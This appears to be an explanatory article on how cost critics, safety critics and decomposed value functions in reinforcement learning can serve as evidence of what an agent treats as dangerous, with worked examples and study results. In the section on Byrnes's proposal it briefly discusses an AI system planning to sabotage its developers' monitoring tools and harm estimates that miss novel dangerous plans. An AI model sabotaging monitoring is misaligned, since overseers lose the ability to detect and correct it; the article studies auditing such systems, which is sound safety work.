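# Separate learned cost estimates as evidence of what an AI agent treats as dangerous

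## What a separate cost estimate is and what it takes to audit one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called the policy, or actor. Most current agents also have a critic, a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow a given state or action. Training uses these predictions to improve the policy.

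Some agents have another critic that predicts harm. Their designers mark unwanted events, such as a collision or a motor driven past its rated torque, with a second signal called the cost, which they keep separate from the reward. A cost critic predicts how much cost the agent will incur. More generally, a "safety critic" is any critic that predicts danger rather than reward, and the field that builds them is called safe, or constrained, reinforcement learning.

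A cost critic outputs a number for any state it is given. This makes it appealing as evidence of what the agent treats as dangerous, because most of what a neural network has learned is stored in its weights in unreadable form, whereas this output is labeled as a cost. How much to trust that label depends on how the number was produced.

### The constrained decision problem

At each time step t the agent receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks whatever comes later: an event t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. For a policy π, the expected discounted totals are

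J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]  and  J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t].

The constrained decision problem is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d, where d is a limit the designer sets.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a limit on expected cost is weaker than a requirement of safety at every step, and different from a cap on the probability of ever leaving the safe region. Without discounting, a robot that has no collisions in nine runs and ten in the tenth averages one collision per run, the same as a robot that collides once in every run.

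The limit is also in an unusual unit, a discounted sum over time. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots under limits that engineers had stated per time step, and converted each per-step limit D into a discounted one with d = D/(1−γ). They capped violations of joint angle, speed and torque at 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, that cap would become 2.5. A critic estimate of 2.5 would then mean that the robot commits violations at the permitted rate indefinitely, and should not be read as a count of accidents.

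### What a cost critic learns

Two functions predict cost. V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onward if the agent follows its current policy. Q_C(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference, Q_C − V_C, is the cost advantage. When it is positive, taking action a has a higher expected cost than following the policy from that state.

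Nobody has to wait for the end of a run to train these functions. After each step the temporal-difference update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V_C(s) ← V_C(s) + α [c + γ V_C(s′) − V_C(s)].

Here s′ is the next state and α is the step size. The update for Q_C has the same form, with the next action drawn from the policy. A neural network is trained by reducing the square of the bracketed error.

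Suppose a robot always drives down a corridor in three steps and hits the wall on the third, at a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 at the end of the corridor, 0.9 in the middle and 0.81 at the start. The critic starts at zero everywhere, with α = 0.5, and updates the states in the order the robot passes them.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
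| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The critic's nonzero cost estimates spread backwards by one state per run. After two runs, it still estimates zero cost at the start of a corridor where a collision is certain.

If the policy changes so that the robot brakes in time on half its runs, the true values halve to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and a critic that was previously exact is wrong until it learns the new values. The value it predicts depends on both the corridor and the policy. It also combines how likely a collision is, how bad it would be and how soon it would happen. At γ = 0.9, a certain collision twenty steps away contributes about 0.12, the same as a 12% chance of an immediate collision.

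### The price of cost

The usual way to make a policy respect the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is adjusted during training. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), while λ rises when the cost exceeds d and falls, never below zero, when the cost is under it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8, then at λ = 2 it scores 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 and training encourages it. At λ = 4 it scores −0.2 and training discourages it, though the critic's cost estimate is the same. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the standard update behaves like integral control in engineering. It responds to accumulated error, so it tends to oscillate and overshoot. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes a cycle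 near the limit in which the multiplier falls once the policy is safe, reward dominates again, and the policy drifts back over the limit.

### Heads, separate networks and learned cost signals

An agent can take cost into account without estimating it separately. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) includes a baseline that trains a single value network on reward minus λ times cost. This network gives an auditor no separate cost estimate to read. At λ = 2, a reward of 10 with a cost of 5 gives zero, the same as a step with no reward or cost. The whole value function must also adapt after every large change in λ, which is slow.

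Designers who estimate reward and cost separately often use one network for both, with a separate output, called a head, for each estimate on top of shared earlier layers. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), on the control of power grids, uses one encoder for both a reward critic and a safety critic, so the encoder must find features that serve both predictions. Liu and colleagues instead use two networks with separate parameters, so that errors in learning the reward cannot directly disturb the cost estimate.

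Kim and colleagues measured how sharing layers affects the accuracy of cost estimates for ten constraints at once. Ten independent networks had 1 million parameters in total and a prediction loss of 0.435. One network with ten heads had a tenth as many parameters and a loss of 0.468, and it took 0.23 seconds for the cost-critic computation instead of 0.56. When they shrank the independent networks to the same total size, the loss rose to 0.534. The spread around each loss was 0.12 or more, so the difference between 0.435 and 0.468 is small compared with the noise. The ten heads shared layers only with one another, and the reward had its own network, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when cost and reward estimates compete for the same features.

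A system can learn the cost signal itself, c, as well as its future sum. *Safe World Model for Joint Trajectory and Beamforming Design* (2026), on mobile base stations, does both. Its world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, includes a predictor of the cost at each step, and a separate cost critic estimates the long-run total from trajectories that the world model generates. A system has to learn the signal when the environment doesn't supply one. *OSIL* (2026) starts from recordings of behaviour known to be undesirable, trains a network to give them higher cost than a general pool, and then trains a cost critic on that network's output. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, likewise learns its cost from human labels. The critic in such a system can predict the learned signal perfectly and still be wrong about harm, because the signal itself can be wrong.

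### Ranking, calibration and bias

A cost critic should at least rank more dangerous states above less dangerous ones, but it can do this perfectly and still give estimates that are ten times too low everywhere. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested a four-legged robot's safety critic separately from the robot's final performance, and found that the critic ranked the visited states by future exposure to danger. That ranking was enough for the critic's job, which was to decide what the robot should practise.

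Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed harm. If a failure-probability critic, which predicts the chance of ever reaching a failure state, is calibrated, about 20% of the cases it rates at 20% end in failure. A common summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, predictions are sorted into bins, and the gaps between each bin's average prediction and observed frequency are averaged, weighted by bin size. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, added a calibration term to the training of a robot's risk predictors and cut this error by a factor of 3.5 without making them worse at telling risky actions from safe ones. So the original predictors separated the actions well enough but gave them the wrong probabilities. If a cost critic is calibrated, the discounted cost that follows a prediction of 5 should average about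 5.

Signed bias is the average of predicted cost minus true cost, so a negative value means that the critic underestimates danger. After three runs in the corridor, it averages −0.43 over the three states. To estimate the true cost, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) defines bias the opposite way, as true minus predicted. It reports an average gap of 0.004 per step for a cost head on a simulated running robot. This is roughly 3% of the peak cost and adds up to about 0.05 over the 14 steps that the agent imagines ahead. That is a good result, but it concerns the cost of single steps, measured on the same batches that trained the head.

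An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Liu and colleagues correct their cost critic by subtracting the same number from all its estimates. That number is the critic's mean output minus the mean cost collected in the latest round of training. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, since the two means cover different states and different lengths of remaining time. Because the correction shifts every estimate equally, a critic that rates safe states too high and dangerous ones too low will still do so afterwards.

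These measurements may not hold outside the situations in which they were made. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations an estimate was learned from and those in which it is used, can make a critic inaccurate even if it passed every laboratory test.

### Setting a threshold

Many systems turn the estimate into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a safety filter replaces the policy's proposed action with a backup action, such as braking, when a danger score passes a threshold. A conformal threshold is set using held-out examples so that the error rate rarely exceeds a chosen level.

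*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes how to set the filter's threshold. The method scores n actions that turned out to be hazards and were not used in training. It takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is δ(n+1) rounded down and δ is the tolerable miss rate. With 99 hazards and a 5% miss rate, k is 5% of 100, or 5, so the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high as the fifth smallest score.

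If the next hazard and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the hundred is equally likely, the new one has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest scores. The filter lets it through only in that case. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this idea for driver warnings and robot grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They stressed that it takes little data, about 1/δ dangerous examples for a miss rate of δ, or twenty for a 5% miss rate.

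The argument does not require the score to be accurate. A random score would also satisfy the bound, by refusing about 95% of all actions, including safe ones. The guarantee therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the critic has learned to recognize danger, while the rate of false alarms provides much more.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over the draw of the calibration examples and over all kinds of hazard. Mootz and colleagues steered a simulated ball through a maze with a movable block and calibrated a filter to miss 2% of hazards. The filter missed 1.8% overall, but 15% of the hazards the block caused. Luo and colleagues add that misses can be correlated. This hardly matters to a single driver, who will seldom face two collisions, but it may matter a good deal to a company with a large fleet.

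The error that the bound covers depends on the examples used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates only on normal runs, so its bound limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also acknowledges that worn hardware, drifting sensors and new operators break the assumption behind the guarantee.

### Three things "the agent believes this is dangerous" could mean

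The statement "the agent believes this is dangerous" covers at least three different claims, though it is easy to infer from a high estimate by the cost critic.

It may mean only that the critic outputs a high number, which anyone with access to the network can check.

It may mean that the information is present in the agent, whether or not any output reports it. In the maze, the camera images showed the block, but the latent, the compressed representation a network builds from its observations, did not contain it. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position, one safe and one not, received practically the same score. No critic that reads only that latent could have told them apart, however well it was trained.

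Or it may mean that the policy changes its behaviour because of the danger. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the other two can be true without this one. Its cost head reads the policy's own representation and predicts the immediate cost of each action. The head's training signal is blocked from reaching that representation, so the head can only use information that was already there. The agent then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted cost, and rescales. Suppose two actions are equally likely and their predicted costs are 0 and 2. At λ = 1, the agent picks the action with the lower predicted cost 88% of the time. At λ = 0, the setting throughout training, it picks each half the time. The prediction and the information behind it are the same at both settings, but the agent avoids the higher-cost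 action only at λ = 1.

The dependence can also fail in the other direction. A policy may avoid a cliff because falling ends the episode and cuts off further reward, even though the cost critic outputs zero.

### Four questions for any cost estimate

An audit of a cost estimate has to settle four things, and an answer to one of them rarely settles another.

1. What does the number denote? The notation is no guide. The safety critic in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) assumes the least costly action at every later step. In a corridor where braking is possible, it would read zero until the last moment, even for a robot that never brakes. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, penalise large outputs during training and then clip the reading to between 0 and d, so that a reading of d means "d or more". Units differ too: the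 benchmark *CRAX* (2026) calls a policy safe if its undiscounted cost per episode stays below 25, and a discounted reading is not comparable with that limit.

2. How accurate is it? The answer needs outcomes from the same policy, with dangerous states reported on their own. If one step in a thousand carries a cost, a predictor of immediate cost that always outputs zero is right 99.9% of the time. Ranking, calibration and bias need separate figures, because a good score on one is compatible with a bad score on the others.

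3. Does the policy act on it? Part of the answer is in the wiring. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) the critic is gone by the time of deployment and the actor runs alone, a common arrangement. The cost critic of Liu and colleagues likewise shapes the policy in training and never touches an executed action. Its reading may help to explain how the policy came to behave as it does, but it is no part of what the policy computes at the moment of acting. Where the critic does run, the direct test is to change its reading, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes.

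4. Does it survive shift and optimisation? Some of the shift comes from the agent itself. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that a newly calibrated filter switches to its backup at different moments than the system that gathered the calibration data, and this may violate the assumption behind the calibration. Optimisation is harsher. A policy trained to lower the critic's reading is drawn to actions that really are safe and equally to actions that the critic underrates, and minimising a noisy estimate pushes it below the truth, as Gao and colleagues explain. An accuracy figure from before that training therefore needs measuring again after it.

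## Value functions split into named parts

A cost critic estimates harm separately from the rewards an agent is trained on. Reward decomposition gives every named part of the reward its own estimate. Researchers first used it to make learning faster, and later noticed that the separate estimates could help people understand an agent's choices. One of the parts can be danger, so much of what they learned also applies to cost critics. For example, with either kind of estimate, it is easy to mistake a prediction about one policy for a prediction about another.

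### Acting on a sum

The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of components, R = Σ w_i R_i. For a delivery robot these might be reaching the goal, colliding and using energy. Each component has its own Q-function, Q_i(s, a), which works like the cost critic's Q_C but counts only that component. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-function:

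Q(s, a) = Σ w_i Q_i(s, a).

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives a short recipe for converting an agent that has a critic. The value network gets one output per component, and each output trains on its own component. The algorithm adds the outputs before it improves the policy, so the agent compares actions by the total.

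The collision part is a cost critic with the sign reversed, and its weight acts as the multiplier λ. But the designer usually fixes the weight, and there is no limit d on the total cost.

Suppose the robot has two actions to choose from, and all the weights are 1.

| | Goal | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −6 | −1 | 3 |
| Action B | 6 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| B minus A | −4 | +5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

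The bottom row shows why B wins, which isn't visible from the two totals. B scores 4 lower than A on the goal but 5 higher on collisions. Without the collision term, A would win by 9 to 5.5. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call this row a reward difference explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Erwig, Fern and colleagues had earlier used named reward types in a similar way in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, to explain the decisions of programs that leave some of their choices to reinforcement learning.

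Three differences are easy to read, but a longer list is harder, and the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. For the first, they add up the chosen action's disadvantages, here 4, and then select its advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that total. Collision, at 5, is enough, so energy is left out. The second part lists the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. They add up the selected advantages except the smallest, which gives 0 here, and find the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds the result. That set contains only the goal, at 4. The explanation is that the agent prefers B because of collisions, despite the goal.

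Both kinds of explanation depend on differences between actions. If A and B both scored −6 on collisions, the danger would be high but would not affect the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues account for this in continuous actions, such as motor torques, with a measure they call influence. They remove one component from the sum and measure how much this changes the direction in which training would push the action. Algebraically, this simplifies to how steeply the component's weighted value changes with the action, so a large value that is nearly the same for every action has almost no influence.

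They applied it to a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The component for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it was stuck at an obstacle and the critic rated standing still above falling. Influence is calculated from the critic, so it describes the push on the policy during training, which the actor may not have followed.

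### Whose future a head predicts

The numbers in the table are only useful if they describe what this robot will do. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, shows how they can fail to. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to speed up learning. A head that covers a single piece of fruit in a maze can ignore most of the maze, so its values are easier to learn. Their agent played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man at above-human level. To train head k, HRA moves the head's estimate towards

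r_k + γ max_a′ Q_k(s′, a′).

The maximum is over head k alone. Each head therefore learns what would happen if, from the next step on, the agent did whatever was best for that one component. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets this rule beside that of a later agent, RD², which uses a single next action for all the heads:

r_k + γ Q_k(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ maximises the sum of all the heads in s′.

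Suppose the robot is one step away from a crowded passage. If it drives through, it will score 10 on the goal and −6 on collisions. If it stops, it will score 0 on both. Driving through has the higher total, so the robot will do that. Ignoring the discount, the second rule gives the step before the passage a goal value of 10 and a collision value of −6. HRA gives it a goal value of 10, from driving through, and a collision value of 0, from stopping, though the robot cannot do both. An auditor who looked at the HRA collision head would see no sign of danger, even though the robot is about to drive into a crowd.

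The HRA head estimates how safe the outcome could be if the robot pursued only safety, so it is the wrong number for predicting what the robot will do. It can still be useful because it separates harm the robot could avoid from harm it can't, and some safety critics are designed to estimate it.

Learning each part separately can also make the agent behave worse. In the example, HRA's total is 10, but the true total is 4. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that their sum differs from the true optimal value and that acting on it is generally not optimal. They accept this in exchange for faster learning. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that earlier research found a counterexample in which learning the parts separately this way leads to a worse policy.

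Juozapaitis and colleagues found a severe case of this problem in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. The gold head caused this, because the agent could still, in principle, collect gold after a wasted move but not after taking the treasure. The total value of waiting counted both the gold and the treasure, so waiting always looked better than finishing.

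The grid was small enough to compute the true value of every component and compare it with what the heads had learned. The average error fell to nearly zero with the shared next action and stayed large with HRA. The paper also proves that, when a table can hold every value and the usual conditions for Q-learning are met, the shared rule brings each head to the correct value under the optimal policy.

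A correct total doesn't show that the heads describe the policy the agent follows. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained every head to estimate future reward for an agent that moves at random. Those heads add up exactly to the value of moving at random. In a fruit-collecting task, this version gave HRA its best results, although the agent picked the highest-scoring action instead of moving at random.

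SARSA, a common algorithm, creates a subtler mismatch. It learns the value of the policy used during training, including the random actions the policy takes to explore. Exploration usually stops after training, but the heads' estimates still include its consequences. A collision head trained this way will overstate the danger from a robot that no longer makes random moves.

### Faults that separate heads bring to light

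Heads trained for the right policy can still predict wrong values, but separating them makes some errors easy to spot. A crash penalty is never positive, so its head should never predict a positive value. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent lands a spacecraft, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the crash head's predictions drifted back and forth across zero once the agent had learned to land. They prevented the head from predicting positive values, which made it easier to read and left the agent's performance unchanged. Juozapaitis and colleagues found much larger positive values for penalties in an HRA agent. They traced the fault to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

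Another head, which predicted the landing reward, was wrong because it lacked information. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before it gives this reward, and the observations don't change during the wait. The head's prediction therefore stayed flat while the true value rose. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counted the time since the craft had stopped moving, and the prediction improved markedly.

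The head that predicts a danger may have little influence on the agent's choices, which makes it harder to tell from the heads what the agent treats as dangerous. Lunar Lander penalizes crashing and also gives small "shaping" rewards, which guide learning by favoring low speed, an upright angle and closeness to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues looked at a state near the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to dominate. The minimal explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty had hardly any effect. Similarly, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the influence of the crash penalty started high and then declined during training.

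These agents landed safely, so in some sense they avoided crashes, but much of that avoidance came from the heads labeled "velocity" and "position". An auditor who looked only at the crash head would underestimate how much the agents' choices depended on staying safe.

### Byrnes's proposal

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, arrived at much the same design while thinking about future AI systems with human-level general intelligence. He expected these systems to have a learned value function, as he believes the brain does. Suppose the developers of such a system want to know whether a thought it is considering is part of a plan to sabotage their monitoring tools. The value function doesn't help, because it shows only that the thought has a high value.

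Byrnes proposed giving the system each reward component separately and training a value output for each. The system would add the outputs whenever it compared options, and policy learning would use the summed prediction error as before. The system would behave the same, but developers could see whether a plan scored well because it followed yesterday's instruction, last week's, or neither. He later pointed out that this works even when nobody understands the plan. A trick for brainstorming might have value only because it helps to prove theorems, which helps to debug code, and so on through ten more steps. The outputs would still show which part of the reward the chain led to.

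Developers could also use separate outputs to steer an agent. Changing the weights would alter the agent's comparisons at once, whereas an ordinary agent's learned values take a while to catch up with a changed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the component predictions hold only for the agent's current policy, so new weights don't show what to expect after the policy has adapted to them. If an operator doubles the weight on collisions, the comparisons change immediately, but the predictions behind them still assume the old behavior.

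Byrnes guessed that twenty outputs would add a few percent to the computation at most, and might make the value function easier to fit. But when MacGlashan and colleagues converted soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, to estimate value components separately in the most direct way, it did significantly worse than the original across eight simulated tasks. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. The direct conversion took the lower estimate separately for each component, which mixed the two networks and made the total too low, so they instead took every component from whichever network had the lower total. They also adopted a training method that keeps the heads from training their shared layers in conflicting directions. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed the original on average, though its scores varied more.

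Byrnes had searched only briefly for earlier work and found nothing close, but commenters pointed him to several examples. Horde, a 2011 architecture, has many value functions that learn in parallel, each for its own reward signal and policy. Successor features predict the future totals of chosen features, so that a value can be computed for any weighting of them. One commenter thought successor features were the closest match because they make the value multidimensional without changing the policy. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had extra prediction heads that its developers added mainly to interpret and diagnose it.

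In later writing Byrnes called his idea "ersatz interpretability", an inferior substitute for real interpretability, because it covers only a fixed list of questions. He also asked whether anyone could trust the outputs when they indicate that a very powerful system's plan is harmless. He considers this essentially the same question as inner alignment, the problem of whether the goals a system has learned match the ones its designers meant to reward.

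Byrnes argues that value estimates are learned from direct experience and respond only weakly to things the system has merely worked out. For example, he has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would cause intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral. In the same way, a harm output might stay near zero for a novel plan even if the rest of the system could foresee the damage. He had already argued in 2021 that advanced AI is dangerous mainly when it comes up with clever ideas that its programmers didn't think of. If so, the estimates are least reliable for the most dangerous plans.

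### What people learn from the bars

Two groups of researchers tested whether values split into named parts help people who are not AI experts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 participants, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted its choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. One group saw bars showing the value of each action under six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

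At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the answers. People who had seen the bars did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). No group got better with practice at predicting the agent's next move, and at some decision points every group did worse than chance. At three of them, the group with neither explanation was the most accurate and the group with both was the least accurate, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed people.

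The bars also appeared to overstate one danger. Those for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative for many actions that attacked enemies, even though the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues called this paranoia and traced it to SARSA. The agent sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and the heads learned to predict more such attacks. Only eight participants noticed the flaw. All eight had seen the bars, but most participants who saw the bars missed it.

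Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared decomposed values with policy summaries, which show an agent in situations where its choice of action makes a large difference. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two online studies, one with a highway driving simulation (127 participants after screening) and one with Pacman (159). Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent prioritized, for example the reward for driving fast or the one for changing lanes.

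The value bars helped significantly in both studies. The summaries helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars brought no significant overall gain, though they may have helped in close cases. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the participants who saw both bars and summaries, 55% ranked these two rewards correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw bars for randomly sampled situations, but the confidence intervals overlap. Without bars, the figures were 26% with summaries and 18% with randomly sampled situations.

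These results show that people can read the bars, but not that the bars are accurate. Septon and colleagues trained their heads with HRA's rule, so each head's estimates were calculated as if the agent would pursue only that head's reward from then on. The heads could still show which reward the designers had made largest, which is what the highway study tested. In the Pacman study, the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed. Although the highway agents lost 3 points for a crash, their three heads covered only the positive rewards, so no bar showed the risk of crashing. xSRL, a method built around a risk critic, comes closer to testing whether people can find out what an agent treats as dangerous.

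### Splitting value over time

Even a correct collision head doesn't show when the collision will happen. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the value by time step instead of by component. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two values look similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split over time, up becomes [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], a single reward at the last step, and down becomes [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], a smaller reward at every step after the first.

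The network has an output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after them. To train it, the method discounts the next state's predictions and shifts them by one place, so the reward expected four steps from the next state becomes the reward expected five steps from the current one. The reward just received fills the first place. The method chooses the next action with the highest total across all outputs, so they all describe the same future. Each output needs its own error term. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the individual outputs did not converge to the right values.

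They retrained existing agents for three Atari games with this design without losing performance. One version scored 399 in Breakout, against 387 for the original agent, and 1,444 in Space Invaders, against 1,324. Training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the outputs showed a reward roughly every eight or nine steps. The next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks and later ones were more spread out, as expected, since the distant future is less certain.

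Towers and colleagues applied their method to rewards and suggest combining it with named components. For a collision cost, the combination would distinguish a certain collision later from a small chance of an immediate one. An ordinary cost critic can give both the same value. With the discount divided out, a certain collision twenty steps away would appear as 1 at step twenty, and a 12% chance of an immediate collision as 0.12 at step zero. A person could then tell whether to brake now or plan another route.

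### Decomposition with a language model

*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a language model during training. The robot's value network has a branch for each reward component, and the system changes the components' weights as the robot learns. Anyone interpreting such an agent's value estimates also needs to know the current weights, because the same collision estimate can count for a lot at one stage of training and very little at another.

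*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to answer questions about finished estimates. Its robot arm picks up objects by color and shape. Each property has a separate network, and the updates to both networks use the same next action. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube with values of 0.557 for color and 0.516 for shape over a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The language model received these numbers as text and explained that the blue cube was a better match on color. It had no other access to the robot's networks, so its explanation could be no more accurate than the values it was given.

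*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the value without changing the agent. A language model identifies the meaningful components in the reward code and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The system then runs the trained policy in a simulator and records every component at every step, which splits the value by both component and time. Kim, Chen and colleagues tried it on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, where the reward combines the errors in two tanks with a penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. The language model chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples. Kim, Chen and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on users.

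This method needs no retraining and avoids HRA's mistake because the simulation follows the agent's actual policy. But the numbers come from the simulator rather than the agent's critic. A simulated collision is evidence about what the policy will do, whether or not the agent has estimated the danger. An auditor could use such a run to check a cost critic. If the critic predicts almost no cost just before a simulated collision, it has missed the danger.

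## Using a risk critic to explain and debug a policy

Even if an agent has no cost estimate of its own, anyone who can record its finished policy in action can train a critic on the recordings to predict how much harm the policy will cause. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) trained two critics this way, one for reward and one for safety violations, and added their estimates to a graph that summarizes the agent's behavior. They wanted users to see where the policy was at risk and developers to be able to fix it without retraining.

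### Drawing the graph

The graph comes from *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method that records up to 500 time steps of an agent's behavior and groups similar states. Each group becomes a node, and the arrows between nodes show which actions the agent takes and how often they lead from one group to another. The user supplies simple descriptions, such as "the car is moving fast", and the method uses them to build a label for each node.

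A clustering algorithm called CLTree groups the recorded points. It scatters artificial points evenly among them and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The tree's splits separate crowded regions from empty ones, and the crowded regions become the groups. Each recorded point includes the state, the agent's action and the agent's estimate of future reward, because the agent may treat two similar-looking states differently.

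A deeper tree gives more groups, which makes the graph more accurate but harder to read. CAPS chooses the depth with the lowest sum of three terms: the error in the values that the graph implies, how mixed the actions are within each group, and a penalty for each extra group.

CAPS already highlighted some nodes as critical using the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers one action, so the choice probably matters. Unlike entropy, a risk estimate can show whether the choice matters because of a danger, such as a cliff, or because of a reward.

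### Critics for a finished policy

xSRL's Q_risk is an ordinary cost critic, the Q_C of the agent's existing policy, and Q_task is its counterpart for reward. Q_risk has its own discount factor, and a violation ends the episode, so each run contains at most one. If a violation costs 1, Q_risk is a probability of failure in which later failures count for less.

The training loss printed in the paper compares Q_risk with the estimate for the next step but omits the cost and the discount, so a critic that output zero everywhere would minimize it. The omission is presumably a misprint, since the accompanying text gives the full discounted cost as the target.

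Training the critics doesn't change the policy or require access to its internals. Q_risk is therefore an outside forecast, and deleting it would not change how the agent acts. Two agents that behave identically would have the same true Q_risk, even if one detects obstacles and the other has memorized a safe route.

Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the policy chooses at least one action there whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold. A robot that always turns away from a cliff in time has a low Q_risk at the edge, so the edge doesn't count as safety-critical. The definition identifies states where the policy is likely to fail and may leave out dangers the policy has learned to avoid.

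Each node displays the average Q_risk of its states, which can hide a rare danger. For example, a node with nineteen states at a risk of 0.02 and one at 0.9 displays 0.064.

### How well the graph matches the agent

The experiments used two simulated tasks, Navigation 2 and Maze, in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries. The original agent learned with soft actor-critic. Shefin and colleagues tested it with and without an adversary that overrode some of its actions. They also tested three protected agents. Two of these, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, have a separate safety policy that can take over from the task policy. The third, SQRL, optimizes task performance and safety together.

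They compared the graphs with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behavior in Navigation 2. The errors are root mean square, scaled so that they are comparable between the two critics.

| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Q_risk error | Q_task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, disturbed | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
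| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

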